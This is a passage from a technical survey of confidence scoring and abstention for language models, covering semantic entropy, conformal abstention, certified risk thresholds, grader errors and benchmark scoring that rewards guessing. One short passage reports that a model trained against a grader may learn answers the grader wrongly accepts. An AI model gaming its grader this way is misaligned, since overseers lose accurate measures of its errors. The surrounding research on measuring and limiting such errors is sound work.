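At an abstention cost of 0.5, Chow's rule answers only when the most probable label has a probability of at least 0.5. No string reaches that, so a system that treats strings as labels abstains, and if it had to answer, it would choose Lyon. The three strings that mean Paris have a total probability of 0.60, so a system that treats meanings as labels answers Paris.

Entropy, −Σ p·ln p, shows the same effect. It is 1.32 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural) over the strings and 0.67 over the meanings. Four equally likely answers would have an entropy of 1.39, so judging by the strings, the model seems almost completely undecided among four answers, although it is choosing between only two cities.

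Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, built a confidence score on this idea and called it semantic entropy. The calculation has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question from the same model.
2. Group the answers that have the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each one entails the other in the context of the question. The context matters because "Paris" alone claims nothing, but as a reply to the question it entails "The capital is Paris".
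3. Add up the probabilities within each group to get p(c) for each meaning c, and calculate −Σ p(c)·ln p(c). The system abstains when this is above a threshold.

For step 2, Kuhn and colleagues used a smaller language model trained on natural language inference. Each new answer is compared with only one member of each existing group, so ten answers that all agree take nine comparisons instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair. The researchers checked the grouping by hand on 300 generated answers and found it 92.7% accurate on one question set and 95.5% on another.

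Step 3 is an approximation because the model could write many answers that the sample doesn't contain. The formula printed in 2023 averages −ln p(c) over the groups with equal weight, which gives 1.20 for two meanings with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, although their entropy is 0.33. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) instead weights each group by its share of the total probability. For models whose probabilities aren't available, it also gives a version that uses the share of sampled answers in each group. In that version, six answers meaning Paris and four meaning Lyon have an entropy of 0.67.

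### How well semantic entropy works

Kuhn and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter model on about 8,000 trivia questions and 8,000 questions about a given passage, sampling ten answers per question. Semantic entropy had an AUROC (the chance that a right answer gets a better score than a wrong one) of 0.83 on the trivia questions and 0.77 on the passage questions. When the model got a trivia question wrong, its ten samples contained 3.9 different meanings on average, and 1.9 when it got one right. Counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79 on the trivia questions but only 0.66 on the passage questions.

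Farquhar and colleagues repeated the test on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five question sets, including ones on biology and school mathematics. The table gives the average AUROC over the 30 combinations.

| Confidence score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy over strings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

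They left out the passages that came with some of the questions because the models made too few errors when given the passages. The results therefore apply to questions that a model answers from memory.

The method requires generating much more text. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers to measure the entropy and one more, at a setting that favours the most likely tokens, to give to the user. Even ten samples measure entropy only coarsely. If a model gives answers with the same meaning 95% of the time, all ten samples will agree in about 60% of cases, and the measured entropy will be zero. The extra samples also don't always help. Yang and colleagues tested how well different scores predicted which mathematics problems a 4-billion-parameter model could solve. Semantic entropy with five answers had a macro-F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.76 for the probability of the least likely token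 in a single answer.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to a question vary in meaning, so a low value doesn't guarantee that the returned answer has the most probable meaning. In the example, the setting Farquhar and colleagues used to generate the returned answer would raise each token's probability to the tenth power and rescale. If the first word determines the rest of the answer, the model would then answer "Lyon" about 99% of the time. A system that has already sampled ten answers could instead return one with the most common meaning.

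Entropy also differs from the quantity in Chow's rule, which is the probability of the most likely answer. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.60 and four other cities have 0.10 each, the entropy is 1.23 nats. If a single other city has the remaining 0.40, the entropy is only 0.67 nats, but "Paris" is just as likely to be wrong. Chow found the same problem in 1957 with tests that depended on the runner-up.

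### Errors the model repeats

Semantic entropy detects errors only if the model's answers vary. Farquhar and colleagues call such errors confabulations, claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answered KRAS G12D. But a model that has learned a common misconception from its training data may give the same wrong answer every time. The entropy is then zero, and the system accepts the answer with the highest possible confidence.

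Wrong answers that a model gives consistently limit how far a threshold on semantic entropy can lower selective risk. Suppose that out of 100 questions, a model gives the same right answer every time to 60, the same wrong answer every time to 6, and varying answers to the other 34. The strictest threshold accepts the 66 consistent answers, and about 9% of them are wrong.

*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) helps explain the limitation. It criticises the 2023 method for lacking a proper theoretical basis and derives semantic entropy from the theory of uncertainty in classifiers. In that theory, semantic entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, the spread in a given model's output. Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing information, is a separate quantity, and a model that lacks the relevant information can still give the same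 answer every time.

Farquhar and colleagues argued that consistent errors were less common than confabulations. The trained classifier in their table could in principle detect both kinds, yet it did worse than semantic entropy, which detects only confabulations. This is weak evidence for their claim, because the classifier had only 400 training questions per set and might have found more of the consistent errors with more data.

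### Several right answers

Suppose a user asks the model to name any city in France, and it answers Paris or Lyon with probability 0.3 each and Nice or Lille with probability 0.2 each. The semantic entropy is 1.37, twice as high as for the question about the capital. A selector based on entropy would reject this easy question even though all four answers are right.

Chow's rule still works in this case if the system knows how likely its answer is to be right. The four answers each have probability 1 of being right, so their probabilities add up to 4, but the comparison between answering and abstaining doesn't require them to add up to 1. The system can't, however, use the probability of writing an answer as the probability that it is right.

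Answers can also differ only in detail, and whether the detail matters depends on why the user asked. One of the models that Farquhar and colleagues tested answered a question about the launch of a television service with either "1998" or "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in different groups and classified the answer as a likely confabulation. If a third of the answers give only the year, the entropy is 0.64, almost the same as for a model split between Paris and Lyon.

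### Answers that are partly right

Translations and summaries are rarely either perfect or useless, so Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) replaced the error rate with average quality in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They removed the outputs with the lowest confidence, averaged the quality of the rest, and plotted this average against the share removed. People rated the summaries from 1 to 5, and an automatic measure scored the translations.

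Chow's general treatment covers this case. A rating from 1 to 5 can become a loss between 0 and 1, for example by subtracting it from 5 and dividing by 4, and the system should abstain when the expected loss is above c. Converting ratings to "right" and "wrong" instead discards information. Suppose one summary is certain to get a 3, while another is equally likely to get a 1 or a 5. Both have an expected loss of 0.5, but if only a 4 or 5 counts as right, the first is certain to be wrong and the second has a 50% chance of being right.

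For texts that contain many facts, Farquhar and colleagues scored each claim separately. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people with little coverage online, extracted 150 claims and found 45 to be wrong. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim might answer, then answered each question three times. The claim's score was the average semantic entropy over its six questions, with the original claim included among the answers. Comparing several versions of a whole biography doesn't work, because one version may start with the person's family and another with their career.

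This score identified wrong claims better overall than asking GPT-4 about them, although one way of asking did slightly better once the system had rejected more than 20% of the claims. The method uses 18 short answers per claim, or about 130 per biography, and most of its mistakes came from questions that did not address the main point of the claim.

Scoring claims separately lets the system delete a doubtful claim and keep the rest. Withholding every text that contained an error would leave very little. A biography had about seven claims, and 30% of the claims were wrong, so if errors were independent, only about 8% of biographies would be free of them.

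### Probabilities that depend on length

The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks as the string gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a 20-token answer 0.12. A threshold of 0.5 would accept the short answer and reject the long one, even if the model were equally certain of the content of both.

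The usual correction for answer length is to average the log-probabilities of the tokens instead of adding them. Kuhn and colleagues found that this made a large difference on questions about passages, where answers vary in length, and none on trivia, where answers are short. Farquhar and colleagues also used it but noted that it has little theoretical justification. The corrected scores are no longer probabilities. For example, two ways of writing "Paris" could each score 0.9, giving their group a score of 1.8, so the 2024 version divides each group's score by the total.

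Even an exact probability for each meaning would only describe how often the model gives an answer with that meaning. To use Chow's rule with a cost c, the system needs the probability that the answer is right, and it has to learn from graded examples how that probability relates to how often the model gives the answer.

### Further training can damage the scores

Developers usually train a language model further after it has learned to predict text, for example by rewarding right answers. As the previous section mentioned, such training often weakened the models' own confidence signals in tests by Zhang and colleagues. They trained three models with a reward of +1 for an answer judged correct and −1 for any other. Accuracy on three sets of factual questions rose in all nine combinations of model and question set, by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points.

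For two of the models, the training usually changed the AUROC little. For the third, Llama-3.1-8B, three scores often got much worse: the average log-probability, the model's own judgement of its answer, and semantic entropy. The probe, a small classifier refitted on graded answers after the training, held up better. When Llama answered 74% of trivia questions, the training raised its selective risk from 7.1% to 9.7% with semantic entropy as the confidence score, but lowered it from 8.2% to 6.0% with the probe.

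The next table gives the average selective risk over all nine combinations, at coverages between 20% and 90%.

| Confidence score | Before accuracy training | After accuracy training |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 31.3% | 27.4% |
| Probe | 31.5% | 26.0% |

The two scores were equally good before training, but the probe was better afterwards. Both systems improved on average because the gain in accuracy outweighed the damage to the ranking. The AURC fell in 28 of 36 combinations of model, question set and score.

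The damage may occur because the reward ignores variation between answers. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times loses as much reward as one that gives ten different wrong answers, so training may turn confabulations into consistent errors, which semantic entropy can't detect.

Yang and colleagues found that training a model to judge its own ability can greatly reduce that ability. They fine-tuned six models to output only a label, "solve" or "delegate", before attempting a problem. On average, these models kept only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Models kept about 100% in both when they wrote out their reasons first and were trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions.

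This damage can go unnoticed because the training labels describe what the model could solve before training. A model that reproduces those labels perfectly may be wrong about what it can solve now. Yang and colleagues therefore had each model attempt the problems again after training and judged its decisions against the new results.

### Stopping partway through an answer

A classifier decides once per input, but a language model produces its answer in steps, and a mistake may be visible long before the end. The stopping rule of Davidov and colleagues, which an earlier section mentioned, therefore applies at every token. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and abstaining a fixed reward r, the system stops at the first token where

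P(the final answer will be right | the question and the text so far) < r.

This is Chow's comparison with c = 1 − r, repeated as the answer grows.

A small network that reads the model's internal state estimated the probability that the final answer would be right. It was trained on finished solutions to mathematics problems, with every position in a solution labelled by whether the final answer was right. The baselines, tested on competition problems, decided whether to abstain either before the first token or at one fixed position. When the systems abstained on 90% of the problems, the small model Phi-3 was right on 64% of the rest, compared with 34% for the best baseline and 16% with no abstention. For a model specialised in mathematics, the corresponding figures were 91%, 75% and 43%.

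At 90% abstention, the system still saved 92% to 95% as many tokens as one that decided before writing anything, and at 10% abstention it saved 63% to 86% as many. None of the alternatives used the finished answer, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy early stopping loses compared with scoring the finished answer.

The rule can also stop too soon. Suppose r is 0.5 and the chance of success is 0.4, but the next step will reveal whether it is really 0.8 or 0, with equal probability. Stopping now earns 0.5. Taking one more step, and then stopping only if the chance is 0, earns 0.5·0.8 + 0.5·0.5 = 0.65 on average. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that waiting can have this value, but their proof that the rule is optimal assumes that the underlying model already earns the highest possible reward, meaning that it correctly answers every question with a reachable right answer. For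 real models, they prove only that the rule does at least as well as either never abstaining or deciding whether to abstain before the first token, provided that the estimated probabilities are exact.

### Unfamiliar texts

Before semantic entropy, the natural confidence score for generated text was perplexity, which rises as the average log-probability per token falls. Ren and colleagues tested it on a model they had trained to summarise BBC news articles and then applied to articles from other publishers, personal stories from Reddit, and chat dialogues.

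The model could confidently produce useless summaries of unfamiliar texts. It sometimes summarized CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". Its average perplexity was lower on a collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles than on the BBC articles it had trained on.

They used Kendall's τ to measure how well perplexity predicted human ratings. It compares pairs of summaries and is 1 if perplexity puts every pair in the right order and 0 if it does no better than chance. On BBC articles, τ was 0.256, or about 63% of pairs in the right order if there were no ties. On dialogues it was 0.068, or about 53%. They had only 100 rated summaries from each collection, so the τ for dialogues is about one standard error from zero.

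Their remedy was to measure how unfamiliar a text is. They averaged the model's internal vectors over the text to get one vector z, and fitted a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ to the vectors of the training texts. The distance of a new text from the training data is

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

They calculated the same distance from a broad sample of web text and subtracted it. A positive result means the text resembles general web text more than it resembles the training data. To combine this with perplexity, they ranked all the texts by each score and added the two percentile ranks. The table gives each score's τ with human ratings of summaries.

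| Score | BBC articles only | All four rated collections |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Unfamiliarity of the summary | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both combined | 0.250 | 0.415 |
| Separate model that checks the summary against the article | 0.337 | 0.381 |

Unfamiliarity is almost useless for predicting which BBC summaries are good. It helps on the mixture because it identifies the collections the model does badly on, so the combined score rejected the Reddit stories and dialogues first. Kamath and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2020, when their calibrator was useful mainly on mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar questions.

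For English-to-French translation, combining the perplexity and unfamiliarity scores raised τ from 0.286 to 0.361 on all collections together. Perplexity was the better single score until the system had rejected about 65% of the translations, and unfamiliarity was better after that.

Scores learned from graded answers can also become less reliable on new kinds of questions. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, the classifier that used the model's internal state did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Davidov and colleagues had better results within mathematics. Their network trained on school problems did almost as well on competition problems as one trained on competition problems, perhaps because the two tasks are much more alike than trivia and biology.

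### Costs that nobody can list

Chow allowed a different penalty for every kind of mistake, but this requires a table with a row and a column for each label, and nobody can draw one up for every sentence a model might write. The errors also vary more than misread digits do. Naming the wrong drug target could mislead a doctor, while giving a year without the day usually harms nobody. The same rough translation may be a good draft for a professional translator but mislead a tourist.

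The reward for abstaining can also change while the model is writing. Davidov and colleagues left this case to future work, but pointed out that a nearly solved problem is worth continuing even at moderate confidence, because little work remains.

In practice, developers let the user choose a coverage or a cap on risk, as Pietraszek proposed for classifiers. Keeping the threshold outside the model lets one model serve users with different tolerances for error, whereas training a model to answer "I don't know" fixes the trade-off between coverage and risk in advance.

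### A grader that returns right or wrong

Many of these difficulties disappear if a grader can mark each answer right or wrong. If the model and its way of producing answers are fixed so that each question x leads to one answer, then by Chow's comparison the system should answer when r(x), now the probability that the grader will mark the answer wrong, is at most c. The number of strings the model could have written no longer matters, because there are only two outcomes.

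If each free-form answer can be marked right or wrong, coverage, selective risk, thresholds and the error guarantees for fixed models work as they do for images. Mathematics suits this kind of marking because a program can compare the final number with the known solution. Zhang and colleagues treat the language model as the predictor and the decision to abstain as the selector.

Chow's predictor chooses the best label from a list, whereas a grader judges only the answer the model wrote, so this part of his theory doesn't carry over to free-form answers. If the model wrote "Lyon" and the correct answer is "Paris", a good selector can withhold the answer but can't correct it.

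The grader also makes mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as right if its overlap with a reference answer, measured by the longest sequence of words they share, was above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the common version of this measure, "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 against the reference "Paris" and fails. If the reference is that full sentence, the wrong answer "The capital of France is Lyon" scores 0.83 and passes. Kuhn and colleagues' conclusions held under the other matching rules they tried. Farquhar and colleagues found word overlap unusable for full-sentence answers, so they asked GPT-4 whether each answer meant the same as the reference and checked its judgments against human judgments.

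Grader errors matter most where the system is most selective. Suppose the grader marks a share f of right answers as wrong and a share m of wrong answers as right. If the true selective risk is R, the measured one is

R·(1 − m) + (1 − R)·f.

If a grader marks f = 3% of correct answers wrong and m = 10% of wrong answers correct, a true risk of 30% is measured as 29.1%, which is close enough for most purposes. A true risk of 2% is measured as 4.7%, and more than half of the apparent errors are correct answers that the grader marked wrong. Even a perfect system would have a measured risk of 3%, so no amount of data could show that it meets a cap of 2%.

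A model trained against a grader may also learn to produce answers that the grader wrongly accepts. Zhang and colleagues therefore used one language model as the grader during training and a different one for the test. This protects the test only if the two graders don't make the same mistakes.

Whether a question counts as solvable also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Yang and colleagues let each model try every problem five times. They counted an open-ended mathematics problem as solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice question if at least three were. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, the problem has a 67% chance of counting as solvable under the first rule and a 6% chance under the second. A selector trained on labels from the first rule may therefore accept problems that the model gets wrong 80% of the time on a single attempt, which is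 all that most users see.

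## 2024 to 2026: Error guarantees for generated answers

Once a grader marks each generated answer right or wrong, an operator can use held-out questions to choose a confidence threshold, much as for an image classifier. The procedure has five steps, most of which rest on an assumption.

1. **Sample questions.** The operator collects questions with reference answers. These must come from the same source as the questions users will ask later.
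2. **Generate answers.** The model answers each question. The model, the prompt and the sampling settings must then stay fixed, because the results describe only that combination.
3. **Score confidence.** Any score is allowed. A poor one lowers coverage but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.
4. **Judge correctness.** A grader compares each answer with the reference. The guarantee limits the errors that the grader marks, which may differ from the real ones. An image classifier avoids this problem because its label either matches the correct one or doesn't.
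5. **Choose the threshold.** The operator takes the loosest threshold whose measured risk, plus an allowance for chance, is within the cap. If the risk can rise under a stricter threshold, the allowance must also cover the number of thresholds tried.

### Agreement with resampled answers

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) measured a model's confidence by how consistent its answers are. Google's Gemini Pro gave its most likely answer to a question and then ten more varied ones. The same model then rated how similar each of the ten was to the first, given the question, and the match count is the number of close matches. A version that takes less computation, the expected match count, uses one prompt to ask the model how many of the ten have the same meaning, and averages the possible replies weighted by their probabilities.

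Unlike semantic entropy, the match count measures support for the specific answer the user sees. In the earlier example, where the model's most likely string was "Lyon" but 60% of its answers meant Paris, "Lyon" would match only about four of the ten answers.

The loss is 1 if the system gives a wrong answer and 0 if it gives a right one or abstains. A stricter threshold can only turn answers into abstentions, so this loss never rises, as conformal risk control requires. The method picks the lowest threshold at which

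(wrong answers given + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of held-out questions and α the target. With 800 questions and a 10% target, it tolerates 79 wrong answers. The theorem guarantees that the probability of giving a wrong answer to a new question is at most α, averaged over the draw of the held-out questions.

They tested the method on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and 4,000 Temporal Sequences puzzles, which ask when somebody could have visited a place given where witnesses saw them. They used a fifth of each set for testing. The table gives results for the expected match count with the rest used for calibration. The last column is the share of wrong answers divided by coverage.

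| Dataset | Target | Coverage | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Wrong answers, share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences | 5% | 66.9% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Temporal Sequences | 10% | 88.3% | 8.2% | 9.3% |
| TriviaQA | 10% | 34.7% | 7.1% | 20.5% |
| TriviaQA | 20% | 88.5% | 14.2% | 16.0% |

On the puzzles, where answers can be long, thresholding the probability of the answer's string gave only 38.6% coverage at the 5% target. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, it gave 45.6% coverage at the 10% target, more than the expected match count did. The plain match count abstained on every TriviaQA question at that target, so even the answers that all ten resamples matched must have included too many errors, which is the weakness of any score based on agreement.

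Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tested versions meant to hold with 95% probability for the particular sample drawn, but the published results don't match the formulas. With ten held-out questions and no errors, one formula gives an upper bound of 34%, so at a 10% target the system should abstain on every question, but in the table for Temporal Sequences it answers more than 99% of them.

### Errors per question and errors per answer

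Conformal abstention limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, which an earlier section called the generalised risk. A user who reads an answer usually cares about the selective risk, the share of the given answers that are wrong. The two are related by

share of all questions = coverage × selective risk.

Suppose the cap is 10% of all questions and users ask 1,000.

| Answers given | Wrong answers | Share of all questions | Selective risk |
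|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 400 | 100 | 10% | 25% |
| 100 | 100 | 10% | 100% |

All three systems meet the cap, including the one that gets every answer wrong. A system can therefore meet this kind of guarantee by rarely answering, even if its answers are unreliable.

The TriviaQA results show the same problem on a real model. Tightening the target from 20% to 10% halved the wrong answers per question, but only by cutting coverage from 88.5% to 34.7%. Selective risk rose from 16.0% to 20.5%. The test set had only about 200 questions, so the increase may be chance, but there is no sign that the remaining answers were more reliable.

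A guarantee on errors per question asked suits an operator who must limit total errors, for example to keep down complaints per thousand queries. If coverage is known, the guarantee also limits selective risk to at most α divided by coverage. At 35% coverage, holding selective risk to 10% would require an α of 3.5%. Lowering α also lowers coverage, so the operator would have to recalculate α.

### Entailment as the test of correctness

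Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) aimed to limit selective risk directly in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*. They count a generated answer as correct if it entails the reference answer, meaning that the reference must be true if the generated answer is. In their example, a question asks who plays Draco Malfoy. The model's sentence names "Tom Felton" and the reference sentence names "Thomas Andrew Felton", so an exact comparison would count the answer as an error.

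Entailment doesn't rule out errors, because an answer that contains the reference fact and adds a false one still entails the reference. Answers can also be labeled correct without meeting the entailment definition. Lee and colleagues list "released in 2008" as correct for a film whose reference date is December 25, 2008, although the year doesn't entail the full date.

People have to label entailment by hand, which is expensive, so one version of the method also uses questions without such labels. A classifier trained on natural language inference marks the unlabelled answers. The hand-labelled answers then show how often the classifier is wrong. Among the answers that the system gives,

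true error rate = marked wrong + wrong but marked right − right but marked wrong.

Suppose the classifier marks 18% of the answers as wrong. If at most 5% of all answers are wrong but marked right, and at least 2% are right but marked wrong, the true error rate is at most 18 + 5 − 2 = 21%. The method puts a confidence bound on each of the three terms and adds the bounds' failure probabilities. It also chooses between two confidence scores, the answer's probability and its agreement with resampled answers, or sets a threshold on each.

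According to the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the selective risk is at most a bound that the algorithm returns with the threshold. The algorithm uses Geifman and El-Yaniv's halving search from 2017, so the returned bound can be above the target and the proof has a gap, as in their work.

Lee and colleagues ran the test on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, with a 25% cap on the error rate and δ = 0.02. They had 4,595 hand-labelled answers from GPT-3.5 and 7,374 from the much smaller Alpaca-7B, and kept a fifth for testing. With 10,000 unlabelled questions, GPT-3.5 answered 73.3% of the test questions with a reported error rate of 15.9%, and Alpaca answered 31.7% with 6.9%. The version that used only hand labels had similar coverage, 75.4% and 29.6%, but needed a third more hand labels. A version that judged answers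 by exact match could not certify the 25% cap for either model.

The reported error rates may have been calculated by dividing errors by all questions instead of by the answers given. For Alpaca, different versions of the method had error rates of 0.7% at 3.3% coverage, 3.6% at 15.8% and 7.3% at 33.9%. These rates rise almost exactly in proportion to coverage, as they would if the calculation used all questions. In that case, the main method's selective risk would be about 22% for both models. This is still under the 25% cap, and it would explain why the reported rates are so far below it, which Lee and colleagues attributed to a loose bound.

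### An upper bound at every threshold

In July 2026, Dong and Shinnou published a simpler method that also limits selective risk, in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. The user lists K thresholds in advance and divides δ among them, which is the remedy described earlier for the gap in the 2017 proof. The method returns the loosest threshold whose upper bound on selective risk is within the cap, or none if every bound is too high. By their theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the method either returns no threshold or returns one whose selective risk is within the cap.

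The experiments covered seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and used semantic entropy over ten answers as the confidence score. For each model, the questions were randomly split in half 100 times, with one half used for calibration and the other for testing. The table shows four of the models on TriviaQA with the binomial bound. Coverage is averaged over the splits that produced a threshold.

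| Model | Error rate, all answered | Coverage, 5% cap | Splits with no threshold, 5% cap | Coverage, 10% cap | Selective risk, 10% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 23.8% | 34 | 51.7% | 8.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 29.9% | 99 | 56.7% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 71.6% | 0 | 93.7% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62.1% | 0 | 99.9% | 8.8% |

Dong and Shinnou's experiments used δ for every threshold instead of the δ/K their theorem requires, which they justified by fixed sequence testing. But that procedure stops at the first threshold that fails, while their published algorithm tries every confidence score in the calibration data and keeps the loosest one that passes. The difference between δ and δ/K matters most near the cap. With 40 errors in 1,000 accepted answers and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 5.2%. Dividing δ among 100 thresholds raises it to about 6.5%. The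 average selective risks in the table are below the cap, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them, and a corrected version would answer fewer questions.

### When the grader passes wrong answers

All of these bounds apply to risk as measured by the grader. If the grader catches 90% of wrong answers and makes no other mistakes, a measured risk of 10% means a true risk of 0.10/0.90 = 11.1%. An operator who wants a true risk of at most 10% has to cap the measured risk at 9%.

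This correction requires knowing how often the grader passes wrong answers, which is hard to measure because wrong answers are rare. Suppose a person checks 100 answers the model gave, finds ten wrong, and sees that the grader passed one of the ten. The estimated rate is 10%, but its 95% upper bound is 39%, and at that rate a measured risk of 10% could mean a true risk of 16.5%.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues add an allowance to their error limit for wrong answers that the grader passes, measured as a share of all questions. On TriviaQA, their grader accepted an answer if it contained at least half of the reference's words. It made no mistakes on 100 answers they checked by hand, so they set the allowance at one percentage point. On the puzzles, the same rule made 13 mistakes in 100, so they had Gemini Pro rate each answer's similarity to the reference instead. That grader made 4 mistakes,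 and they set the allowance at 5 points, so the 5% target on the puzzles guarantees an error rate of at most 10%. An appendix to *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) proposes choosing the grader's cut-off and the abstention threshold together, from one calibration set.

Lee and colleagues' bound accounts for the classifier's mistakes but not for those of the people who label the answers.

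Dong and Shinnou's TriviaQA grader accepts an answer if its sentence similarity to the reference is at least 0.6, and their bound doesn't account for grading errors. The grader may be too lenient. By its grading, Qwen2.5-3B is wrong on 16.3% of the questions. In the 2024 experiments, Gemini Pro answered nearly all of its TriviaQA questions and was wrong on 19.5% by the word test. The questions and prompts differed, but a 3-billion-parameter model is unlikely to know more trivia than Gemini Pro. If the similarity grader accepted half of the wrong answers, a 10% cap on measured selective risk would allow a true selective risk of 20%.

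### New subjects and low coverage

In the main experiments for all three methods, the calibration and test questions came from the same dataset. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that real use can violate this assumption. Suppose a system is wrong on 5% of the history answers it gives and 25% of the science answers. If a fifth of the calibration answers are about science, its selective risk is 9%, within a 10% cap. If users later ask more about science, so that half of the answers are science answers, the risk rises to 15% with the same model and threshold. Rewording the prompt can also raise the risk, because it may change both the answers and their confidence scores.

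Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested what happens when the dataset changes. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-14B to judge whether the original model's answers were right, then used 500 TriviaQA questions to convert its scores into probabilities. The system answered only if the probability that its answer was right was above a required level, either 65% or 85%. On new TriviaQA questions, it answered 30.9% on average, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. When it used the original model's own confidence instead, it answered 20.2%, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong.

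They then applied the same selector to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, without recalibrating it. Their scoring rule rewards an answer only if its chance of being right is above the required level, and gives 0 for abstaining. Averaged over the two levels, the selector scored below 0 on NQ-Open, which is worse than always abstaining. The selector had no formal guarantee, but certified thresholds also require calibration questions that resemble the new ones.

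Low coverage limits the value of a guarantee even when it holds. Dong and Shinnou blame the model and its confidence score, not the calibration method, when no threshold passes, but their results show that the method matters too. With risk capped at 5% on TriviaQA, the binomial bound produced a threshold in every split for four of the seven models. Hoeffding's inequality, a looser bound they also tested, produced none in any split for six of the seven, including three of those four. At δ = 0.05 and with 1,000 accepted answers, Hoeffding's inequality adds 3.9 points to the measured risk, so the measured risk would have to be about 1% or lower to meet the cap.

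With Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, 86 of the 100 splits produced no threshold at the 5% cap. In the other 14, the system answered 4.1% of the questions with an average selective risk of 5.5%, above the cap. The theorem allows this because returning no threshold counts as a success. When most samples can't certify a cap, a sample that does is likely to be a lucky one, and the user can't tell this from the threshold alone.

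## 2025 to 2026: Abstention costs in language-model scoring and training

A threshold outside the model lets the operator choose the abstention cost c. Test designers and model developers also choose one, often without saying so, when they decide how many points "I don't know" earns on a test or how much training should reward it.

### Why right-or-wrong tests favour guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring helps explain why models keep producing hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements.

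If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error or abstention earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever p is above 0. In Chow's terms, abstaining has the same cost as an error, so c = 1 and the threshold 1 − c is 0. For example, a model that guesses the birthdays of 3,650 strangers will get about ten right and outscore a model that abstains.

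Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, but under its instructions, an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They therefore doubt that a few extra hallucination tests would help much while the main benchmarks still favour guessing, and want to change how those benchmarks are scored instead.

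### A penalty stated in the question

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and state it in the prompt, together with the scoring rule. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then pays when

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. (The 2025 preprint lists 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) At t = 0 there is no penalty, so the scoring is ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

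This is Chow's rule from 1957 with an abstention cost of c = 1 − t. His formula for unequal costs gives the same threshold when an error costs t/(1 − t), abstaining costs 0 and a correct answer costs −1.

Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state the threshold. Otherwise, a cautious model does well under a high penalty and a bold one under a low penalty, so no single model is best in general unless it is always right. If the test states the threshold, one model can in principle adapt to every threshold. They suggest checking this by comparing a model's accuracy and error rate across several thresholds.

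Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published the peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature*. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes the *Nature* version's rule as giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. An answer with probability p of being right scores p on average, so answering is again better than abstaining when p is above t. Each model's new score is t + (1 − t) times its old one, so both versions rank models in the same order.

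### Two models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is OpenAI's set of short factual questions. Each reply is graded right, wrong or not attempted. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the preprint, compares two of the company's models on this test. The last four rows of the table can be calculated from the first three.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
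| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Selective risk | 54% | 76% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty 3 | −56 | −201 |

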